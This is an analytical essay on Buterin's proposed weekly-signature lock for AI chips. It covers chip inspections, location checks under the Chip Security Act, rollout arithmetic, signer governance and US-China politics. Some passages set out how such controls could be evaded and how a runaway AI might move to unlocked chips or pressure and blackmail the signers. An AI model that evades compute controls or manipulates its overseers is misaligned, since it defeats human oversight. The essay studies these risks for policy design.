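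At a data center, inspectors would count the chips, examine the seals, and have a sample of chips prove which firmware they run and which version numbers they still accept. The record of used permissions should match the date. During a pause, inspectors could also read the electricity meter. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full power would use about 7 megawatts before cooling. Power readings can't easily distinguish AI training from a weather simulation, but that wouldn't matter under an all-or-nothing pause, because every locked chip should be idle. Older, unlocked chips at the site could still be drawing power, which would make the readings harder to interpret.

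Inspectors could detect large-scale cheating by testing a small random sample of chips. Suppose someone has altered 10,000 of a million locked chips, enough for a large training run. Inspectors who tested 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only 100 chips were altered, they would have to test about 30,000 for the same chance, though 100 chips would also be much less dangerous.

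Inspectors need a list of all the chips, however, to choose from them at random. In the researcher David Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG, chips would enforce the rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that nobody could justify so much trust in a new technology. They expect early versions to need occasional inspections, and therefore a registry of the chips' owners and locations.

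Buterin's plan would need a registry too, because he suggests random inspections. The signers still couldn't use it to exclude anyone from the weekly permission, but a government that wanted to seize the chips could use it to find them.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are also trying to track chips, but their aim is to stop smugglers from taking advanced ones to China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act for this purpose in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Congressional leaders now plan to add the act to the annual defense bill, along with two other chip export measures. Tim Scott, the Senate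 Banking Committee chair, gave the last approval they needed on December 3, but they had not yet released the final text, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce could choose among several methods, including visits to the buyer's site and signals that reveal a chip's location.

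The most technical of these methods relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Several servers can narrow down the area. Internet traffic takes indirect routes, so the result typically shows only which country the chip is in. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

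A location check is very different from Buterin's lock. It reports where a chip is but doesn't stop it from running, and the bill covers chips abroad but not those in American data centers. One government would decide how to act on the reports. If engineers connected the check to an off-switch, whoever ran the servers could disable just the chips in one country or those belonging to one owner.

The law could still help produce some of the parts. A chip that answers location checks needs a secret key that its owner can't copy, and it usually needs protected firmware too. The bill also requires Commerce to study stronger mechanisms and lets it require them later. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculated that requiring them could take about four years after the law passes. Rehman, who has no legal training, also noted that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections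 but does not require them to be random, so owners might have time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The bill permits but does not require a record of where every exported chip is, which could later help verify a treaty.

### Nvidia and China

Nvidia publicly opposes off-switches. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers, had hidden functions for tracking it or shutting it down. Days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He argued that hackers could exploit any such feature, and cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which had a spare key for the authorities.

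Nvidia seems more relaxed about location checks. The trade group for American chipmakers, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Foster is right, the obstacle to tracking is more commercial than technical. Building an off-switch that a determined owner could not disable is a much harder problem, and his account does not show that Nvidia could do it.

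Reber's security argument applies only partly to Buterin's lock. The lock would not be secret, and anyone who wanted to run chips during a pause would have to steal three keys. Shutting chips down would be easier, since an attacker would only have to stop one signer from publishing its signature. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not want to buy a chip that others can turn off.

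In July 2026, China's government denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defense bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of those bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing was objecting to restrictions under American control, so its reaction is weak evidence of whether it would accept a lock that it could inspect and that applied equally to American chips.

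The dispute over the H20 suggests that China would ask to inspect the chips itself. Nvidia's promise that the chip has no hidden switch did not settle the matter, and a promise that a chip contains only the agreed switch would be harder to believe. Chinese engineers would need to study the full design, open chips they chose themselves, and visit the factories that make them. American engineers would need the same access in China, where chipmakers are trying to replace Nvidia's products with their own.

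## How much computing power a pause would remove, and when

A pause would stop only the chips that contain a lock, so it can't cut the world's computing power by more than those chips' share of it. Buterin's target of a 90 to 99% cut, which he repeated in December 2025 according to Basu, could therefore be met only some years after production of locked chips begins.

Some hardware would stay outside the scheme permanently, including consumer devices and the chips of any country that refused to join. Buterin accepted a cut of less than 100% to avoid putting kill switches in consumer laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries. AI chips already made without a lock would also keep running, but they would matter less as new chips outnumber them.

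### How fast locked chips would spread

Assume that the world's AI compute grows by a factor g every year, that every new chip has a lock from a certain date, and that no old chip retires. After t years, the total is g^t times what it was at the start, while the unlocked chips still provide what they did on the first day. The locked share is then:

locked share = 1 − g^(−t)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has estimated g in more than one way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The 2.5-fold figure describes new chips rather than total compute, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. The two rates are already close, as Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*,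 put the growth of total compute at 2.6-fold.

Li's headline figure of 4.6 measures the capacity to run AI agents, not raw compute, which is the number of simple calculations chips can do per second. An agent's speed also depends on how quickly chips fetch data from memory and pass it to each other. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that takes both into account. Newer chips have improved more on this index than in raw compute, so old chips make up a smaller share of the capacity to run agents than of raw compute.

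| Years after locked production begins | Locked share of raw compute (g = 2.5) | Locked share of capacity to run agents (g = 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 78% |
| 2 | 84% | 95% |
| 3 | 94% | 99% |
| 4 | 97% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99% | 99.95% |

The locked share of raw compute reaches 90% after about 2.5 years and 99% after about five years. If the share is measured by agent capacity instead, it reaches those levels after about 1.5 and three years. The raw-compute figures are safer for planning, because the estimate that agent capacity grows 4.6-fold a year comes from a single year of data.

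Nvidia's recent switch to Blackwell chips suggests that the formula is realistic. Sales began in late 2024, and a year later two Blackwell products made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60% of all AI compute, so these two products made up about two-thirds of Nvidia's total after a year, close to the 60% in the table.

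The formula's assumptions could be wrong in either direction. If growth in compute slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the locked share would take almost six years to reach 90%. Epoch AI sees some sign of a slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If old chips lasted only three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, the locked share would reach 90% after two years and 99% just before three. Unless the retired chips were destroyed, however, owners could plug them back in during a pause. Locking half of the existing chips through new firmware would save about nine months, the time compute takes to double.

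An announced start date would also encourage buyers to stock up on unlocked chips. If they brought forward half a year's purchases, the 90% mark would arrive half a year later. Factories might not be able to make the extra chips, since *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) found that a shortage of fast memory limits AI chip production.

A large country that stays out of the scheme permanently lowers the maximum share of computing power that a pause could remove. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. If China kept a tenth of the world's compute outside the scheme, a pause could remove at most 90%.

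Even if everyone joined, there would be little time to lock enough chips. Petrie thought existing chips could support licensing within a year. If every chip sold from January 2028 had a lock, the locked share of raw compute would reach 90% in mid-2030 and 99% in early 2033. On the shorter of the two timelines Buterin described in November 2026, AI able to destroy the world could arrive before the end of 2029, when the locked share would be a little over 80%. The critics he answered in January 2025 expected superintelligence around the start of 2031, when the locked share would be 94%. But if locked production began four years later, almost no compute could be switched off by either date.

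### How far back a pause would take the world

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 90% cut returns it to its level 2.5 years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level five years earlier. These periods match those in the rollout because stopping every locked chip leaves only the unlocked stock, which is the stock from the day locked production began. The minimum compute a pause can reach is therefore the level on that day. If the compute of January 2028 turns out to be enough to build a dangerous system, a lock introduced that month can't prevent someone from building it. Each year of delay in starting locked production makes the minimum 2.5 times higher.

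A rough check against sales data suggests that a 90% cut in January 2026 would have returned global AI computing power to about its level at the end of 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the total had passed the equivalent of 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by that month, so the cut would have left about 1.5 million. The sales that Epoch AI lists up to the end of 2023 add up to about 1.6 million, though they omit some manufacturers.

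The end of a pause could be dangerous too. If factories kept delivering locked chips at the usual rate of growth during a two-year pause, total computing power would be more than six times as large by the time the signers resumed. If the pause had cut the compute in use by 90%, ending it would raise that compute about 60-fold overnight. The real jump would probably be smaller, because fewer companies would buy chips they couldn't use, but Buterin has warned that sudden jumps in technology tempt governments to attack. The signers could make the increase more gradual by signing for one week in eight at first, then one in four, and so on.

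### Doing more with fewer chips

Buterin calls hardware a target that "seems very robust to changes in technology", and AI companies' spending supports his view. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. Companies probably wouldn't pay for that much compute if better methods were a cheaper substitute.

The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Even at the slowest of these rates, existing abilities would become ten times cheaper in just over a year and a hundred times cheaper in about two. For those abilities, this would roughly cancel a 90% cut in computing power by the end of the shortest pause Buterin has in mind, one year, and a 99% cut by the end of the longest, two years.

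This comparison is too pessimistic about a pause. Part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, most of which would be idle during a pause. The figures also measure the cost of repeating what the best models already do, which is easier than building a better one. The search for better methods uses a lot of compute too, because researchers test their ideas by training models, and a pause would stop most of those experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how an AI company might divide its compute, with 64% going to research on making AI more capable and 19% to serving customers. Researchers also increasingly hand work to AI agents, and a pause would take away most of those agents. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

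Limiting compute is therefore a good way to delay more capable AI by a year or two, but a poor way to stop people from using an ability that AI already has. The signers would do much more good by using a pause before a company trains a dangerous model than after someone has published it.

Buterin accepts that compute can't be a lasting target. He expects that anything possible on a supercomputer "will likely be possible on a laptop" five years later. This is believable for running a model but much less so for training one. Suppose a laptop has a tenth of the power of a data-center chip, and a company runs a leading model on a rack of 72 such chips. The rack is then 720 times as powerful as the laptop. Closing that gap in five years would require nearly a fourfold improvement each year. The cost of running models has been falling much faster than that, though a laptop's small memory would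 be a further obstacle.

Training is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its Grok 4 model. A laptop that sustained 40 trillion operations a second would need about 400,000 years to do that many. To cut that to one year, laptops and training methods together would have to improve 13-fold every year for five years.

Someone with a laptop doesn't have to train a dangerous model if they can download one, and that is enough to limit how long the lock would be useful. Exempting consumer hardware would weaken the pause only slightly at first, because home devices exchange data over the internet far too slowly to train a large model together. After several years the exemption could matter a great deal, and ending it would mean putting locks in the devices that Buterin promised to leave alone.

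### What a year or two could buy

Buterin argued that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, so he must have meant "understated" when he wrote that the value of one or two years "should not be overstated".

Covid vaccines are probably the best recent example of wartime mode. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. Vaccines have often taken about ten years to develop, so the emergency made the work roughly ten times faster, though decades of earlier research helped. A pause would still be very valuable at that rate, because two years would allow about 20 years of normal progress, a large part of the half-century that critics thought d/acc's defenses might need.

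How much an emergency helps depends on the work. With enough money and people, governments could refit thousands of schools with air filters at the same time, because engineers already know how to do it. Making superintelligence safe may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, and adding staff may not produce them much sooner. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published the day after Amodei's essay, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't expect researchers to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even if AI speeds up their work.

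A pause would also take away much of the AI that could speed up that work. People might relax, since the danger would seem to have passed. After Covid, the urgency faded, and in 2024 Buterin was still complaining that governments hadn't paid for basic defenses against the next pandemic. A pause would therefore need a plan, money and staff in place before it began.

### The cost of stopping everything

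As Buterin argues, having a pause button would burden developers little, but using it would be very disruptive. The leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute, so companies with no connection to superintelligence would lose computing power too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists smaller language-model companies, biology, robotics, image generation and recommendation systems among the likely users of the rest. A pause would cut off a hospital that analyzes scans on rented chips at the same time as a laboratory training a new model.

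The financial damage would be large. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If an AI chip has a useful life of about three years, a two-year pause would waste most of it. Lenders would suffer too. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would soon invest more cash than their operations brought in. Buterin wrote in the same essay that any delay to technology and growth has costs that are "hard to overstate". By that standard, the signers would need strong evidence before they stopped anything.

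The most awkward drawback of a pause for d/acc is that it would weaken some defenses. Air filters work without AI, but developers increasingly rely on it to find and fix flaws in software. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, worked backward from published security fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. The attacks cost about $1,000 each and worked on versions whose users hadn't yet received the fixes. An attacker could run such a model on a few legacy chips while most of the chips that defenders use stood idle. Developers could reduce the danger by repairing as much software as possible before a pause, but the signers may not be able to give them much notice.

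Larsen and Dean propose a more selective slowdown. AI companies would disclose how they divide their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and the companies would then move compute away from research on more capable AI. In their example, the share for that research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

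This cap could gain about as much time as Buterin's shorter pause, and hospitals could keep their diagnostic tools. But it works only if auditors can tell research from ordinary use, and a government could exempt its own military projects from the audit. Buterin's all-or-nothing lock avoids both problems. The two would work well together, with the cap for the years of growing concern and the lock for an emergency.

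### What would still be running

The remaining 1 to 10% would still be a lot of compute. One percent of the world's total in January 2026 was equivalent to 150,000 H100 chips. In September 2024, the largest AI data center, Colossus 1, had 100,000, and it had 200,000 the following February, according to Epoch AI. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, one percent of the January 2026 total could train a model like Grok 4 in about three months, and ten percent could do it in about ten days. The total has probably more than doubled since January 2026, so the same percentages could now train such a model faster.

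Training near the frontier would require chips that are close together and well connected. Legacy chips scattered around the world don't meet that requirement, but those in large data centers built before the lock would. A 99% cut in computing power could therefore allow one company to continue training near the frontier, especially if it could rent or buy old chips from others.

A 100-fold cut in computing power would also leave enough to run many AI agents. Li and Bye estimated that the compute built over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents that use today's most capable models. The remaining one percent could run hundreds of thousands to a few million. Buterin is right that a cut of this size could decide a fight with a runaway AI, but only if the AI can't move to unlocked chips. Defenders would have to find those chips and cut their power or network connections,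 so they would need a list of the chips' locations.

The remaining compute would belong to whoever had bought the most chips before the lock, mainly large American companies. They could use it themselves or rent it to the highest bidder, and an AI laboratory could probably outbid a hospital. The signers couldn't allocate it, because their signatures have no effect on legacy chips, but the governments of countries with many old chips could seize them. EconoTimes reported on December 1, 2026, that Buterin fears a closed race could leave decisions about advanced AI to a few institutions. A pause that stopped everyone except the owners of old chips could have the same effect.

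Governments could prevent some of this by buying up and destroying legacy chips, or by reserving a small number for hospitals and emergency services. Reserving chips would mean deciding who deserves them, which Buterin designed the lock to avoid. Slowing locked chips to 1% of normal speed, as RAND's licensing scheme does, would reduce every owner's computing power by the same proportion.

The signers could get a similar result without changing the hardware by signing for only one week in ten. Average use of the locked chips would fall by 90%, and no one would have to judge which uses were worthwhile. This would suit work that can wait, such as climate research, but not hospitals, which need their tools every week. A dangerous AI would also have full computing power for a week at a time, so this schedule would be better for slowing research than for stopping an attack.

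## Who would sign, and what three vetoes mean

Three organizations would control most of the world's AI computing power under the 3-of-3 rule, and Buterin has not named them. He asks only that they be "major international bodies" and that at least one have no military affiliation.

A single civilian signer could stop armies from running their locked chips by withholding its signature, even if the other two signers were military alliances that wanted to continue through an emergency. But a military signer could shut down every hospital's locked chips in the same way.

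### Candidates for the three keys

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a civilian body with about 180 member states, is the closest existing model. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls this level of control by an international body unprecedented for a voluntary agreement, and thinks countries accepted it because they strongly believed in the danger. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more.

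However, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency with the same mandate would therefore restrain other countries but not the United States and China, which lead in AI and matter most.

The IAEA also depends on others to act. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the same five countries have vetoes. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, changed its mind, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. A signer could act without the Security Council, because the chips would stop when it withheld its signature. Governments would therefore have much more reason to try to control the signer than the IAEA.

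A signer would also need staff who can judge whether an AI system is dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models but belongs to one government. The UN General Assembly's independent scientific panel on AI, created in 2025, has a broader membership but only writes reports. Even an expert agency could be as slow to accept evidence against its earlier advice as the World Health Organization was over airborne Covid.

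Spies would try to steal the signers' keys. In 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, has the most relevant experience in protecting a key used worldwide. Four times a year, its staff and volunteers from several countries open safes at a guarded site and sign the records that protect the internet's address system, while a camera broadcasts the event.

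In February 2020 a safe jammed and delayed the ceremony by several days. Internet users noticed nothing, because the previous signatures were valid for several more weeks. If signers published on Thursday for a week that begins on Monday, they would have only three and a half days to open a jammed safe.

No existing body has the legal authority to stop a private company's chips worldwide, so governments would have to grant that authority by treaty. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded more than three years later, in July 1957. A similar wait for the treaty would be tolerable if chipmakers started adding locks at once, because locked chips would take about two and a half years to reach 90% of computing power anyway.

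### Stopping by doing nothing

When members of an international body disagree, the body usually does nothing. Under Buterin's rule, the chips stop if a body fails to sign. A strike, an unpaid electricity bill or a quarrel over who should chair the board could have the same effect as a decision that AI had become too dangerous.

Each signer could reverse this default in its own rules. A deadlocked board would keep the chips running if staff had to sign every week unless the board voted to withhold, but it would stop them if the board had to approve every signature. Requiring board approval would be especially fragile in an organization that decides by consensus, as NATO does. If each of NATO's 32 members independently had a 1% chance a year of blocking approval for a bad reason, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%.

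There could therefore be far more than three vetoes over the world's chips. A treaty would have to specify how each signer decides, as well as how many signatures the chips require.

### False stops and missed emergencies

The 3-of-3 rule makes the chips more likely to stop in a real emergency, but also more likely to stop without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each signer, deciding independently, has a 5% chance a year of wrongly refusing to sign and a 70% chance of rightly refusing in an emergency.

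If each of the three signers independently signs 95% of the time when they should, all three sign 85.7% of the time (0.95³), and the chips stop needlessly the other 14.3%. If each signer wrongly signs 30% of the time in an emergency, all three do so 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and the chips stop the other 97.3%. If two signatures were enough to run the chips, they would stop only when at least two signers refused.

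| Signatures the chips need | Refusals that stop them | Chance of a false stop in a year | Chance of stopping in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14.3% | 97.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 78.4% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 34.3% |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests an arrangement like the one in the last row for chips that need operating licenses. A license from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so they would all have to agree to disable it. This is meant to prevent governments from abusing the power to disable chips, and it does that well, but in this example it would fail to stop the chips in about two-thirds of emergencies.

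Over ten years, the chance of at least one false stop would be 79% under the 3-of-3 rule and 7% under a 2-of-3 rule. The 7% is probably too high, because it includes years in which two signers wrongly refuse at different times.

Whether the extra false stops are worth accepting depends on how often emergencies happen and how much damage each kind of mistake does. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an emergency each year. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 catches an additional 18.9% of emergencies, which raises the chance of catching one in any given year by 0.38 percentage points. It also adds a 13.5% chance of a false stop in years without an emergency, which raises the overall yearly chance of a false stop by 13.3 percentage points. The stricter rule is better if missing an emergency would be at least 35 times as bad as a false stop.

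A missed emergency that killed billions of people would be far more than 35 times as bad as a week without AI chips. The comparison is closer if a false stop lasts a year, or if governments respond to it by abandoning the lock and then don't have one in a real emergency. Buterin's rule is therefore easier to defend if the signers can quickly correct a mistake.

### Signers who make the same mistake

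Real signers would not decide independently, because they would read the same test results, hire from the same universities and hear from the same governments. In the extreme case, where all three always make the same choice, they would act as a single signer, with a 5% chance of a false stop and a 70% chance of stopping in an emergency, whatever the rule.

In a less extreme example, a government wants its AI companies to keep going and has a 20% chance of pressuring all three signers into signing during an emergency. If the pressure fails, each signer independently has an 87.5% chance of refusing. Each still refuses 70% of the time overall, but the chips now stop in only 79.8% of emergencies under the 3-of-3 rule and 76.6% under a 2-of-3 rule. The stricter rule's advantage has fallen from 19 percentage points to three.

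Shared mistakes also cause false stops. Suppose a convincing hoax has a 2% chance each year of fooling all three signers, and each signer's total yearly chance of a mistake, including the hoax, is still 5%. The yearly chance of a false stop then rises from 0.7% to 2.3% under the 2-of-3 rule. Under the 3-of-3 rule it falls from 14.3% to 10.7%, because more of the mistakes happen together.

Choosing signers with different funders, experts and sources of evidence could therefore matter as much as the number of signatures. In his reply to Scott Alexander, Buterin complained that AI thinkers in the San Francisco area had moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. Three bodies that depended on the same few governments would also be a small coalition, even if they were nominally international.

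### What would count as a warning

Buterin would use the pause if there were "warning signs" that AI close to superintelligence was starting to do things that risked catastrophic damage, but he doesn't say which signs would be enough. The signers wouldn't have to agree on this under the 3-of-3 rule, because the chips would stop as soon as the most easily alarmed signer refused to sign.

A treaty could instead name particular abilities. Finke mentions AI that can copy itself without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. But nobody has defined such levels in a way that still works when people try to get around them. A loosely worded rule about cyberattacks might already have stopped the chips, since the open model GLM 5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox.

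Counting accidents would be simpler. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But companies could hide accidents to avoid a pause, and people who wanted a pause could cause accidents deliberately. An incident count also reflects AI already in use, while the greatest danger may come from an unreleased model.

The earliest evidence would probably be inside the AI companies. To see it, signers would need the right to test unreleased models and to hear from employees without their managers' permission. The lock doesn't provide this information, so without those rights signers would have to rely on public reports and whatever the companies chose to tell them.

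Some discretion seems unavoidable, because nobody can list every dangerous thing a new kind of AI might do. A treaty could still require a signer to publish its reasons within a few days of refusing, which would help the others spot a mistake.

### Deciding when to restart

Any one signer can start a pause by refusing to sign, but all three must sign to end it, so a pause lasts until the most cautious signer is satisfied. Suppose each signer independently has a 20% chance every month of deciding that it is safe to resume, and then doesn't change its mind. A single signer would take five months on average to agree. Getting all three to agree would take 8.7 months, while getting any two would take 4.2.

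Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end one. Finke compared arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that states when its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty can end. Most instead explain how an unhappy member can leave.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI partly by how accurately they track the danger and how easily everyone can check them. These criteria often conflict. Anyone can check whether two years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI is safe, and companies could spend the time preparing to race as soon as the pause ends. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may dispute its verdict or its membership.

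Safety tests have a similar problem. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without anyone getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If passing such a test were enough to end a pause, with billions of dollars at stake, companies would have a strong incentive to choose the easier test.

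Finke recommends putting the question off. The agreement would run for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If governments couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke's agreement would cap the computing power that developers use for training, but existing AI services would continue. Buterin's pause would stop those services and is meant to last two years at most, so a five-year delay wouldn't work for it. The signers would have to work out most of the conditions for relaxing the pause before they used the lock.

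Nothing in Buterin's outline enforces the two-year maximum. Chipmakers could add a rule that the lock accepts two signatures instead of three once a pause has lasted 104 weeks. After that, one signer could no longer keep the chips off indefinitely, but two who still saw a danger could. The rule would need a clock that owners couldn't speed up. It would also tell AI companies when they would need to persuade only two signers.

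### Putting pressure on a signer

Someone who wanted to stop the world's AI chips would have to bribe, threaten or disable only one signer. A criminal who had bet against chip companies' shares could make a fortune from a single missed signature. A signer could also use its veto to bargain, for example by refusing to sign until governments increased its budget.

Anyone who wanted to end a pause would have to win over every signer that was refusing. This would be difficult if all three had refused, but a single refusing signer would face the full pressure alone. Anthropic's recent spending on computing power and infrastructure works out to more than $700 million a week, more than the IAEA's regular budget for a year. Several companies losing money at that rate, and the governments that depend on them, would have a strong reason to make the signer give in.

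Governments have put this kind of pressure on international officials before. In 2002 the United States led a vote to remove José Bustani, head of the OPCW, less than two years after its members unanimously re-elected him. An international tribunal later ruled the removal unlawful, but he did not get the job back. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court. Long terms, secure funding and legal immunity would help a signer resist, but the Bustani case shows that a powerful member may break the rules and accept the consequences.

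An AI might also pressure the signers. Buterin lists convincing people to trust it or to distrust one another among the ways AI could take over the world. An AI that needed the locked chips could try either method on the signers, or blackmail them. Requiring fresh permission helps here because the AI would have to succeed with all three signers every week.

A country that has secretly found a way around the lock poses a subtler danger. Aarne and Petrie consider chips whose rules can change only with every participant's approval. A country that had broken the lock on its own chips could refuse to approve the repair and become the only one free of the rules. They think the possibility of this advantage might make some major states reject such an agreement. Under Buterin's proposal, a country that had broken the lock would benefit from getting a signer to refuse, since a pause would stop its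 rivals' chips but not its own.

### States and armies that leave the lock out

The signers can't exempt anyone's locked chips, but a government could still exempt its army if it were able to order chips without locks.

Even a small exemption would become very valuable during a pause. A 99% cut in January 2026 would have left the equivalent of 150,000 H100 chips running. An army with a secret stock of another 100,000 would then have controlled 40% of the remaining computing power, up from less than 1% before the pause.

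Building such a stock would be difficult without help from abroad. Aarne and Petrie wrote in 2025 that no country had a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggested that governments could keep production spread across countries. A country that could make its own chips would still need time to replace the locked ones, which would give others a chance to react. Factory inspections would make secret production riskier, but an open refusal to install locks would call for diplomacy rather than technical measures.

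The all-or-nothing signature also makes it harder to punish a country that leaves. Ordinary treaties let members withhold benefits from those who break the rules, but under Buterin's proposal, a country could stop installing locks and still use the public signatures to run its older locked chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is tougher on countries that stay out. Members would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent those countries from developing superintelligence. Only members could own AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. This would close more gaps than Buterin's proposal, but it might involve the kind of force against small countries that he wanted to avoid.

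Recent US policy shows why he objects to selective controls. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) nevertheless described the result as licensing in practice.

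Buterin's lock is all-or-nothing, so no government could have used the weekly signature to stop Anthropic's chips while its competitors kept running. But the Commerce Department could still have used export controls to order Anthropic to withdraw its models, and could do the same to any company it disliked after a pause ended.

### The United States and China

A pause on the scale Buterin wants would need both the United States and China. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that such an agreement could last. In a rough version of it, each side values the present balance of power at 1, winning the AI race at 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If the side that breaks the agreement has a 75% chance of winning and the race has a probability *r* of ending in catastrophe, then breaking the agreement is worth:

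(1 − r) × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 × (1 − r)

This is less than 1 if *r* is above 11%, close to the threshold of about 10% that they give. The result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win. If a government values winning at 3 instead of 1.5, it will break the agreement unless it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 56%. The model also assumes that keeping the agreement avoids all the major risks.

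Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

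US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks included this. EconoTimes reported that Canada's account of Xi's talks with Prime Minister Mark Carney promised closer cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable.

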